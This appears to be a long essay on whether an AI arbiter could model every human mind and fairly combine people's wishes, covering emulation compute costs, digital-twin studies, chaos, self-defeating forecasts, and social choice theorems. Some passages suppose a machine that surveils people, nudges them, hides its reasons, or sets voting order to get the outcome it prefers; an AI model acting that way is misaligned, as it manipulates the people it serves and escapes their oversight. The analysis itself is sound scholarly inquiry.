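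In 2026, Rodriguez and Cox presented a podcast interview, recorded that July, about a plan to spread the power of AI widely and keep the transition reversible, with the United States and China agreeing to slow down. Even under this plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If growth continued at that rate, the economy would grow about a thousandfold during a ten-year treaty with no review. Shulman has suggested that countries may need to hold elections more often when technology changes this fast, and treaties seem to need more frequent review for the same reason.

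## Could one machine model every human mind?

An arbiter can enforce a water agreement with a river gauge, without knowing anything about the farmers. By contrast, Goertzel's simulator and coherent extrapolated volition both start from models of living people, perhaps all of them. Emulating everyone would probably take more electricity than the world now generates. Predictive models could run on today's hardware, but existing ones are much better at describing groups than at telling individuals apart.

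### The cost of emulating everyone

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed to match one brain. The method he relied on most counts the signals that pass between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between cells, and each passes on a signal about once every 1 to 10 seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

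Modeling 8.2 billion people at 10^15 operations a second each would take about 8 × 10^24 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so each person would need about one chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so half as many chips might be enough at that precision. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8.2 billion of them would draw up to about 5.7 terawatts.

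The world doesn't generate that much electricity. According to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total. This implies that the world used about 3.2 terawatts on average. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's range.

| Operations a second for one brain | For 8.2 billion brains | H100-class chips | Power for the chips | Compared with world electricity use |
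|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8.2 × 10^22 | 82 million | 57 gigawatts | About 2% |
| 10^15 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 8.2 billion | 5.7 terawatts | 1.8 times |
| 10^17 | 8.2 × 10^26 | 820 billion | 570 terawatts | 180 times |

Cooling, networking and other equipment would roughly double these power figures, based on the overheads in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If modelling each brain took 10^21 operations a second, the chips alone would draw about 33 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

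*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. The middle row of the table requires about 400 times the number sold. But *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world would have enough chips for the first row in 2027 and for the middle row in 2032, if it used them for nothing else.

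The second date is doubtful because 8.2 billion chips at $25,000 each would cost about $205 trillion, or nearly two years of world economic output. Companies' yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing at the recent pace unless AI transforms the economy. Better hardware would help, and physics evidently allows machines far more efficient than the H100, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and all human brains together use about 164 gigawatts.

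An arbiter could also save power by running each emulation only when needed. If it ran 1 percent of the emulations at a time, the figure in the middle row would fall to the figure in the first. But an emulation that had been switched off for a year would have no information from that year, so the arbiter would have to update it before consulting it.

Memory and the speed of moving data may be harder limits than arithmetic, and Carlsmith assumed the computer had enough of both. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the brain's anatomy at every step. Storing the strengths for a single brain in the fast memory of H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, would take 125,000 chips.

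Carlsmith's estimate is also about matching what a brain can do, which is easier than copying a particular person. A copy needs a scan of that person's brain, detailed enough to preserve what makes them different from other people. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. They made it from thin slices of a dead fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and most people would want a scan that left theirs intact.

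### Forecasting without copying

Predictive models would need far less storage than emulations because people have so much in common. Eight billion emulations would each contain a separate record of how to peel an orange and why it is rude to laugh at a funeral. A language model stores such knowledge once and needs only notes on how each person differs. A two-hour interview runs to about 6,500 words, or 40 kilobytes. Interviews with everyone alive would take up about 320 terabytes and fit on sixteen 20-terabyte hard drives.

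Running the model would also take relatively little power. Epoch AI estimates that a chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a message, so answering one question a day about each of 8.2 billion people would take about 5 gigawatt-hours a day. That is an average of 205 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the roughly 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI thinks would be needed to power all the AI chips sold as of 2025. Reading an interview before each answer would take more energy, but even ten times as much would require only about 7 percent of that power.

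As with the cotton buyers, the main loss is the reasons. The model can write a plausible explanation in a farmer's voice, but the explanation may still be wrong. Nobody can find the farmer's own reasoning by inspecting the model, because the model never copied that reasoning.

A predictive model also learns from what people have said and done, so it is likely to be least reliable when they face something new, such as living under a judge that knows their minds and that nobody can defy. With an emulation, the machine could put a copy of a person in that situation and watch what the copy did. The notes behind a predictive model go out of date too, since a man who gave his interview in March may lose his wife in April.

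### How well machines predict individuals

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews were enough to model individual people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart.

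The simulations matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers, and the participants matched about 81 percent of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. But simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71 percent on the same scale. Most of the accuracy therefore came from these broad traits, and two hours of conversation added 14 points.

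The participants were also inconsistent, changing about a fifth of their answers within two weeks. An arbiter that wanted to respect their opinions would often find that they had no settled opinion, however good its model was.

The simulations matched the participants much better as a group than individually. The researchers also ran five social science experiments on the participants and on their simulations. The same four experiments produced the expected effect in both, and the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Five experiments are too few to establish the correlation to two decimal places, but the gap between group and individual results is large.

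Suppose 60 of 100 farmers below the dam would accept a late flood in return for money. A model that gives every farmer a 60 percent chance of accepting gets the total right but can't identify any of the 40 who would refuse. The model would be useful to a government planning a referendum, but not to a judge who has to know which families have graves in the valley.

Toubia and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built "digital twins", language models that answer as particular people, from survey answers instead of interviews. For *Twin-2K-500*, they collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans. The twins matched about 72 percent of the answers that the people they modeled gave to held-out questions, while the people matched about 82 percent of their own answers when asked again. The ratio between these figures is close to the one in the interview study.

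Members of the same group then tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) reported an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, this amounts to being right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

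The 72 percent accuracy and the 0.2 correlation are compatible because a model can be accurate just by predicting the most common answer. If nine people in ten say they would return a lost wallet, a model that predicts yes for everybody is right 90 percent of the time without any information about any of them. A high correlation requires predicting who will answer differently, which is the purpose of modeling individuals.

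Peng and colleagues found that the detailed personal data helped the twins rank people, but did little to help them predict a particular person's exact answer or even estimate the average. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, and they worked better for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. If the same were true of an arbiter, it would model the minister in the dam dispute more accurately than it modelled the farmers.

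*A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, an existing language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and in nearly every experiment it did better than models psychologists had built for that particular task. It could still predict choices when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

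Critics soon found that Centaur could predict people's choices without thinking as they do. When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tested its short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur tended to keep predicting the original participants' choices, apparently from patterns in their earlier ones.

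This is stronger evidence against the claim that Centaur captures human cognition than against the claim that it predicts choices. But the two claims are hard to separate for an arbiter, which would have to judge new cases. A model's past accuracy supports relying on it in a new case only if the reasons it was accurate still apply.

Survey answers and laboratory games also differ from the events that bring people before a judge. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes With a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. The best entries accounted for about a fifth of the differences between families in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth for the other outcomes,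 such as eviction. A simple formula using four facts did almost as well.

These teams used older methods, and a few thousand families give a program little to learn from. An arbiter with records of billions of lives would surely do better. How much better depends on whether the missing information already existed in those families or arose only from later events, such as a landlord's decision to sell the building.

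### Differences too small to measure

Some things may be unpredictable however much the machine knows. In a chaotic system, small errors in what the forecaster knows grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, and a forecast is useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days. To make it last twenty days, the forecaster's measurements have to be a thousand times more accurate, and for thirty days, a million times. Weather forecasting has run into this problem. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from local historical averages.

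The brain may be partly like this. Single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically or quite regularly. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has settled what this means for the whole brain. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Chaos could also make emulation require much more computing power, because simplified nerve cells would no longer be good enough and the computer might have to simulate proteins or even atoms. That would move the estimate towards the bottom of the table or beyond it.

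A reader of their article replied that a program can use random numbers wherever the brain uses chaos. This is a good answer if the aim is a machine that thinks as well as a person, and it may even be enough for an emulation that thinks like you. But an emulation with your memories and temper might still come to have different ideas from yours. The machine could run it a hundred times, with a hundred times the computation, to estimate how often you would refuse an offer, but it still couldn't predict whether you will refuse it this time.

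Other readers objected that a machine that can act doesn't need to predict far ahead. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can keep it within reach of her flippers. A machine that watched people continuously could correct its forecasts every second and nudge anyone who drifted. This works only while the machine stays in contact with people, so one reader suggested that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free someone from its influence, though Goertzel's Steward would presumably have cameras there too.

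Chaos also leaves a great deal predictable. A person's character may be predictable even when their next remark isn't, much as a place's climate is easier to predict than its weather. A farmer who won't sell the land where his parents are buried is unlikely to change his mind because one nerve cell fired early. In most disputes, this is the kind of fact a judge needs. Chaos would matter more to a guardian trying to predict the hour when a troubled man will do something terrible.

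### Forecasts that people hear about

Even with perfect measurements, the machine could not always tell people correctly what they will do. Suppose Otto has either tea or coffee every morning, and resents the machine so much that he always chooses the drink it didn't announce. Whichever drink it announces, it will be wrong, although it knows exactly how he decides.

The machine can still forecast Otto's choice correctly if it keeps the forecast secret. Suppose it plans to announce that he will order tea. It can work out that Otto will hear this and order coffee, write "coffee" on a card, and seal the card in an envelope until after breakfast. The card will be right because Otto's choice depends on what the machine announces, but not on a card he never sees.

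An arbiter has more trouble keeping its forecasts secret, because it acts on them. If it predicts that Otto will attack his neighbour and sends the police, Otto learns of the forecast when they arrive. In Asimov's Multivac story, the danger grew each time the officials acted on the forecast. A settlement offer can also reveal a forecast, since a minister offered 13 million may guess that the machine expects her to accept that amount, and hold out for more. An arbiter whose forecasts depend on secrecy would have to hide its reasons as well as its predictions, as the Machines do in "The Evitable Conflict".

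It is easier to make a correct public forecast about a crowd than about Otto. Suppose that when the machine announces that x percent of voters will support the dam, some supporters stay at home and the true figure becomes 66 − 0.2x. If it announces 60, the result is 54, but if it announces 55, the result is 55 and the forecast is correct. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a correct forecast like this always exists if the public's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. No announcement is correct for Otto because his reaction jumps from one drink to the other.

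Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. If the machine announces that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it announces that the bank is safe, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Because both forecasts would be true, the machine can't use accuracy to choose between them. It has to decide what should happen to the bank, so it would be governing even if its only power were to publish honest predictions.

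### What no predictor can know

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). He defined an inference device as anything that can be set up to consider a question and then answers yes or no. An astronomer with a telescope qualifies, and so does a superintelligence. A device can infer a fact about the world if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, it can be set up so that its answer is sure to be correct.

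No such device can answer every question correctly. One it must fail on is "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers no, the correct answer was yes, and if it answers yes, the correct answer was no. More computing power or better data wouldn't help. The proof doesn't depend on chaos and holds even if everything that happens is fixed in advance.

Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other. If the first can infer the second's answers, some setup of the first makes it always give the same answer as the second. If the second can infer the first's, some setup of the second makes it always give the opposite answer. Someone could use both setups at once, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and different.

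So if one machine could infer every answer you will give, you could not do the same to it. The theorem also rules out a world in which several superintelligences all fully predict one another. A supporter of a single arbiter might take this as an argument for having only one, while a pluralist might find it reassuring that rivals could not all predict one another completely.

The theorem probably has limited practical importance. It shows that a device must get something wrong, but the error may be on a trick question about itself. A machine could fail every such question and still forecast nearly everything that eight billion people do tomorrow, though it would have trouble forecasting its own response to them.

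### How much an arbiter has to know

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, whose theorem is much weaker than the title suggests. Writers on control often cite it to show that a ruler needs a complete model of its subjects, but it doesn't prove that.

Their theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured predictability by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability of one outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied.

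A sluice gate lets surplus river water past the farmers' fields. The river is high on half the days and low on the other half. The fields get the right amount of water if the gate is open when the river is high and shut when it is low. Shutting the gate when the river is high floods the fields, and opening it when the river is low leaves them dry. A gatekeeper who tosses a coin each morning gets the right level half the time, a flood a quarter of the time and a drought a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the outcomes is 1.5 bits. A gatekeeper who always sets the gate to suit the river gets the right level every day, so the entropy is zero.

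Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators works like the second gatekeeper. The state of the system determines that regulator's response, because choosing at random between responses that lead to different outcomes only adds variety to the results. They called this matching of responses to states a "model". In the example, the whole model is "high, open; low, shut". It doesn't include where the river rises or why it floods, and it couldn't be used to forecast tomorrow's level.

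The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good regulator must contain a simulation of what it regulates, or understand it in any ordinary sense. If two states call for the same response, the simplest regulator treats them alike. The Sysop blocks the laser whether the man who fired it was jealous or drunk. "Good" also has a narrow meaning here, since a gatekeeper who flooded the fields every day would also score zero. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state of the system, which is a large assumption when the system consists of people.

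John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, made several of these complaints in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger result. In his version, the regulator receives only some evidence about the system and must select what to store before it is given its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the best regulator has to store everything the evidence implies about the system. This stored information is a model in a much fuller sense.

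A global arbiter has a reason to learn everything about everyone, because its authority covers any dispute between any two people and it can't predict which facts will matter. A machine with one fixed job can ignore most of what people are like.

Even a broad arbiter could wait for a dispute before modeling anyone. If 20,000 farmers live below the dam, and Carlsmith's middle figure is right, emulating all of them would take about 20,000 chips and 14 megawatts, which is well within the means of an AI company today. The machine could also ask the farmers directly, and use its models only when somebody has a reason to lie. The Steward can't wait, because it has to find the plotter before anyone complains.

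Coherent extrapolated volition seems to require modeling everyone, but a sample would be enough for some purposes. By a standard statistical formula, the machine would need a random sample of only about 2,700 people to be 99 percent confident of a range like Yudkowsky's 78 to 82 percent, assuming it can correctly work out what each of them would want.

A sample of that size would tell the machine very little about small groups. If 82,000 people, or one in 100,000, would object to a plan more strongly than anyone else on Earth, there is a 97 percent chance that none of them would be among the 2,700. To find them, the machine would have to model far more people, with models good enough to identify the unusual ones. Today's digital twins tend to make unusual people seem more ordinary than they are.

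## Can everyone's wishes be combined into one verdict?

Even if the machine knew exactly what everyone wants, it would still have to turn billions of different wishes into one decision. Economists have proved that no method of doing this can meet certain reasonable-looking demands all at once. Knowing more about each person helps only up to a point, because the machine also needs a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

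### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose the dispute over the dam has three possible outcomes: a large dam (A), a small dam (B) or no dam (C). Three groups of equal size care about it. The townspeople upstream want electricity, so they rank the outcomes A, B, C. The farmers want a small dam to hold back the winter floods, but a large one would take their June water, so their ranking is B, C, A. The taxpayers would rather build nothing, but if they have to pay for a dam, they want one big enough to earn the money back, so their ranking is C, A, B.

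If the groups vote on two outcomes at a time, A beats B by two groups to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Whichever outcome the machine picks, there is another that two thirds of the people prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The machine could put two outcomes to a vote and then match the winner against the third, but the order would decide the result. If it starts with A and B, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins. By setting the order, the machine could get whichever of the three outcomes it preferred while obeying the majority at every step.

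### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a procedure that takes everyone's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he wanted it to meet:

1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
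3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the group's ranking follows whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second.

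The fifth condition is the most controversial. Suppose the machine gives two points to each group's first choice, one to its second and none to its third. All three outcomes tie on three points. Then the farmers decide that they prefer the large dam to no dam, though they still like the small dam best. The large dam now beats the small one by four points to three, although no group has changed its mind about which of those two it prefers.

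Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Others think Arrow's conditions are too demanding. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that the habit of treating Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox led many economists to think the study of social welfare was a dead end.

Reading every mind wouldn't be enough for a machine to escape Arrow's theorem. Arrow wanted a procedure that could handle any set of rankings because people have to choose the procedure before they know what everybody wants. A machine that already knew would only have to handle the rankings people actually have, but if those rankings formed a cycle, knowing them wouldn't remove it. The machine's builders would also have to choose the procedure before the machine had read anyone's mind, and the procedure would have to keep working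 as people changed their minds.

Ian Little, an early critic of Arrow, objected in 1952 that when tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and that the new order need not correspond to the old one in any particular way. If he was right, the machine can ignore the fifth condition. The townspeople might then gain or lose a dam because the farmers changed their minds about something else, and they would have no rule to appeal to.

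### What strength of preference adds

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose each group gives 10 to its first choice, 6 to its second and 0 to its third. The 6 means the group would be as happy to get its second choice for certain as to take a gamble with a 60 percent chance of its first choice and a 40 percent chance of its third.

With these numbers, all three outcomes total 16. But if the farmers liked having no dam almost as much as a small one, and gave no dam 9 instead of 6, it would win with 19. Everyone's ranking would stay the same, and so would the cycle. Strength of preference can therefore settle disputes that rankings can't. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that the most promising way out of Arrow's result is to use richer information of this kind and compare it between people.

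The comparison is the difficult part. The table shows what happens if the machine multiplies one group's numbers by 1.1.

| Whose numbers the machine multiplies | Large dam | Small dam | No dam | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 16 | 16 | 16 | Three-way tie |
| The townspeople's | 17 | 16.6 | 16 | Large dam |
| The farmers' | 16 | 17 | 16.6 | Small dam |
| The taxpayers' | 16.6 | 16 | 17 | No dam |

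The multiplication doesn't change how the townspeople rank the options or which gambles they would accept, because 6.6 is still 60 percent of the way from 0 to 11. The verdict depends on whether their first choice is worth 10 or 11 on the scale that gives the farmers' first choice a 10, and nobody's choices can show which is right.

How much the machine has to compare depends on its rule. If it picks the option with the highest total, it only has to compare people's gains and losses. Adding 100 to all the townspeople's numbers would not change its choice, because every option's total would rise by the same amount. But if it helps whoever is worst off, it has to compare how well off people are, and the extra 100 would mean that the townspeople never qualified for help.

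The machine could instead rescale everyone's numbers to run from 0 to 10, but then someone whom the dam mildly annoys would count as much as someone who would lose her home. The result could also depend on options that nobody wants, which would give a good deal of power to anyone who could add options to the list. Suppose an engineer proposes a fourth plan, a huge dam that would block the river, bankrupt the taxpayers and generate no electricity. The townspeople and the farmers rate it 0, but the taxpayers rate it −10. When the machine rescales the taxpayers' numbers, no dam stays at 10, the large dam rises from 6 to 8, and the small dam rises from 0 to 5. The small dam now wins with 21 points, against 18 for the large dam and 16 for none.

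### Whether reading minds could supply a common scale

Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that no observation could show which of two people was more satisfied.

A machine that could inspect brains would have evidence that neither man had. If two people's brains were physically identical, it would be strange to insist that one was ten times as upset as the other. But the farmer's brain and the minister's differ, so the machine has to assume which features of a brain measure how much its owner cares. Counting active nerve cells may give more weight to people with bigger brains, while counting how many degrees of satisfaction a person can tell apart will give more weight to fussy people. Two machines could agree on every physical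 fact about both brains and still disagree about how much each person cares. The evidence might rule out that the minister cares a thousand times as much as the farmer, but it might not rule out 1.1 times as much, which is enough to decide whether the dam is built.

The machine would also have to decide what to compare. A farmer who has been poor all his life may have learned to want very little, while a rich man may be furious about a small loss. If the machine compares the strength of their desires, it will favor the rich man, but if it compares how well their lives are going, it probably won't. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) examines the old claim that groups can't choose without comparing people's welfare. The claim is false if read narrowly, since majority voting requires no such comparison. But the paper finds that current theory gives some support to a broader reading.

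People make these comparisons all the time. A nurse treats a broken leg before a grazed knee without worrying that the child with the graze might feel things a hundred times more intensely. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) argues that comparisons between people are legitimate in the theory of voting. Such comparisons seem most reliable when the difference is large, so a rough scale might serve the arbiter well in those cases.

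In close cases, a mistake also does less harm because the totals are nearly equal. This is a good reason not to give up on comparing people. But the losing side would still be right that it lost because of the scale used to compare them, not because of the facts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a powerful argument for adding people's numbers together. He assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, by weighing the value of each result by its probability, and that whoever decides for the group does the same. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group's decision-maker is too. In 1955 he proved that the decision-maker must then be maximising a weighted sum,

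W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference. Here u₁ is the value of the outcome to the first person and w₁ is the weight that person gets. If the decision-maker also prefers whatever benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights are positive.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving the townspeople a weight of 1.1 and everyone else a weight of 1 is the same calculation as the second row of the table. So the machine may have a good reason to add, but it still has to decide how much each person counts.

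Amartya Sen, another economist, objected that the numbers describe how people choose between gambles and need not measure how well off they are. In 1967 Peter Diamond raised a problem about fairness. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and each would benefit equally. A weighted sum with equal weights does not distinguish between giving it to the first patient, giving it to the second and tossing a coin. Most people would think the coin fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that patients care about fair treatment, so their numbers should already reflect it. If so, the machine would have to know how they felt about the way the choice was made as well as about getting the medicine.

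Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities. Two governments might both prefer war to peace because each is sure it will win, though at least one of them is wrong. The machine could use its own, better estimates, as it would under coherent extrapolated volition, but it would then overrule a preference that both sides share.

### Lying, and learning to want

Voting systems normally have to rely on what people report, and people can sometimes get a better result by lying. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) each proved that no voting rule can prevent this if it picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, allows at least three options to win, and doesn't make one voter a dictator.

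Suppose the machine matches the large dam against the small one, then matches the winner against no dam. If everyone is honest, the result is no dam, which is the worst outcome for the townspeople. But if the townspeople pretend to prefer the small dam in the first vote, it beats the large dam and then beats no dam, which gives them their second choice.

A machine that reads minds would ignore voters' lies about their preferences, which is an advantage, but it might also lose useful information. Lehtinen argues that strategic voting is beneficial if we assume voters behave realistically and judge the results by total welfare. One possible reason is that people are most willing to abandon their favourite when they badly want to avoid something worse, so their lies carry information about how much they care. The machine could read this directly, but to use it, the machine would again need a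 common scale for comparing how much different people care.

People could also change how strongly they want something, which would give them more influence if the machine adds up strength of feeling. The townspeople could meet every evening to talk about life without electricity until the thought of losing became unbearable. They wouldn't be lying, and in a close case a 10 percent increase in feeling would be enough to change the verdict. The farmers and taxpayers would have the same incentive, so the verdict might end up unchanged, with everyone much more miserable about losing.

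The machine could disregard wishes that people had cultivated to gain influence. But it would then have to judge why people want things, and most political convictions come partly from spending time with people who share them. Using only rankings would remove the reward for intensity, but people could still change their rankings to influence the verdict. If a drug could change preferences for a week, the townspeople could take it before the verdict and sincerely prefer the small dam until it wore off.

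### Voters who can be copied

If people could run as computer programs, a group could get its 10 percent much more easily. Suppose each of the three groups has 1,000 members, all of them uploads, and the townspeople make 100 copies of themselves in total. The copies want what the originals want, so the townspeople's wishes count 1.1 times as much, and the large dam wins.

If every running mind had an equal vote, power would go to whoever could afford the most computers to run copies. The machine could instead make each original share one vote with its copies. This works well on the first day, when a woman and her 99 copies agree about everything. Twenty years later, the copies have different friends, work and opinions, but each still has only a hundredth of a vote. The machine could give a copy its own vote once it had become different enough, but someone would have to decide how much difference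 is enough, and copies would have a reason to disagree with one another until they qualified.

Yudkowsky proposed limiting the vote in coherent extrapolated volition to people alive when the process begins. This postpones the question of whose wishes count, because the first voters would have to decide which later minds to admit, and their decision would affect every vote after that.

A mind that runs ten times as fast as a human brain may experience ten days of disappointment in one of our days. If the arbiter adds up disappointment, perhaps that mind should count ten times, but then the owner of a faster computer has more influence on the verdict.

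### The Habermas Machine

Researchers have started using AI to combine people's views on a much smaller scale. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain.

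People in groups of about five each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and chose the most promising drafts. The participants ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, which the participants ranked again.

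The aim was "common ground", meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper about the system. The paper also favors using rankings instead of strength of preference, because adding up strengths rewards people who exaggerate and relies on the questionable assumption that the machine can weigh one person's against another's.

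The Habermas Machine counts the rankings by the Schulze method, which settles many cycles by relying on the larger majorities. In the dam example, all the majorities are the same size, so the result would be a three-way tie. The method stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote, a property called independence of clones, but it has no similar protection against nearly identical voters.

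Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator. The machine's statements averaged 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

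People's own opinions also moved closer together. The gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position grew by about eight percentage points, roughly what would happen if one person in 25 changed sides. In the first main set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Just reading one another's opinions had no such effect. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything special about the machine.

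Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system simply sided with the majority. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, for example, but views on Brexit did not change.

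Critics mostly object to the Habermas Machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation is supposed to express, and that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to maximise, what to train on and how to combine opinions already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but says AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The Habermas Machine can do little to strengthen those relationships because its participants never talk to one another.

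*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences between drafts instead of asking. This matters less here than it would for an arbiter, because participants rank the last four drafts themselves. A bad prediction can't make them endorse a bad draft, though it can keep a good one from reaching them.

### Several statements instead of one

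A single statement may hide deep disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore had a machine write a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people.

They wanted the list to be fair in a precise sense. Suppose 100 people get five statements, and each statement represents 20 of them. The list is unfair if at least 20 people would all rate the same statement 7 or higher, but each of them is represented by a statement they rate below 7. The same test applies at every other rating.

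Fish and colleagues proved that a step-by-step procedure always produces a fair list of statements if an AI can do two things perfectly: predict how much a given person would like a given statement, and find which of all possible statements would best satisfy a given number of people in a group. Real language models do both imperfectly, so the researchers separately tested how well the models perform.

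In the trial, the machine used the views of 100 Americans on abortion policy to write five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well the statement assigned to them captured their view. Of these, 84 said "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". That is impressive for a subject that divides Americans so badly. However, the definition of fairness applies the same cut-off to everyone's ratings, so it assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. This is again the problem of a common scale, though a mistake about the scale does less damage in a list of opinions than in a verdict.

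*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) continues this work. It treats the task as electing a committee whose members are statements, and mentions an earlier list of five statements that represented Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

### Delegates that deliberate alone

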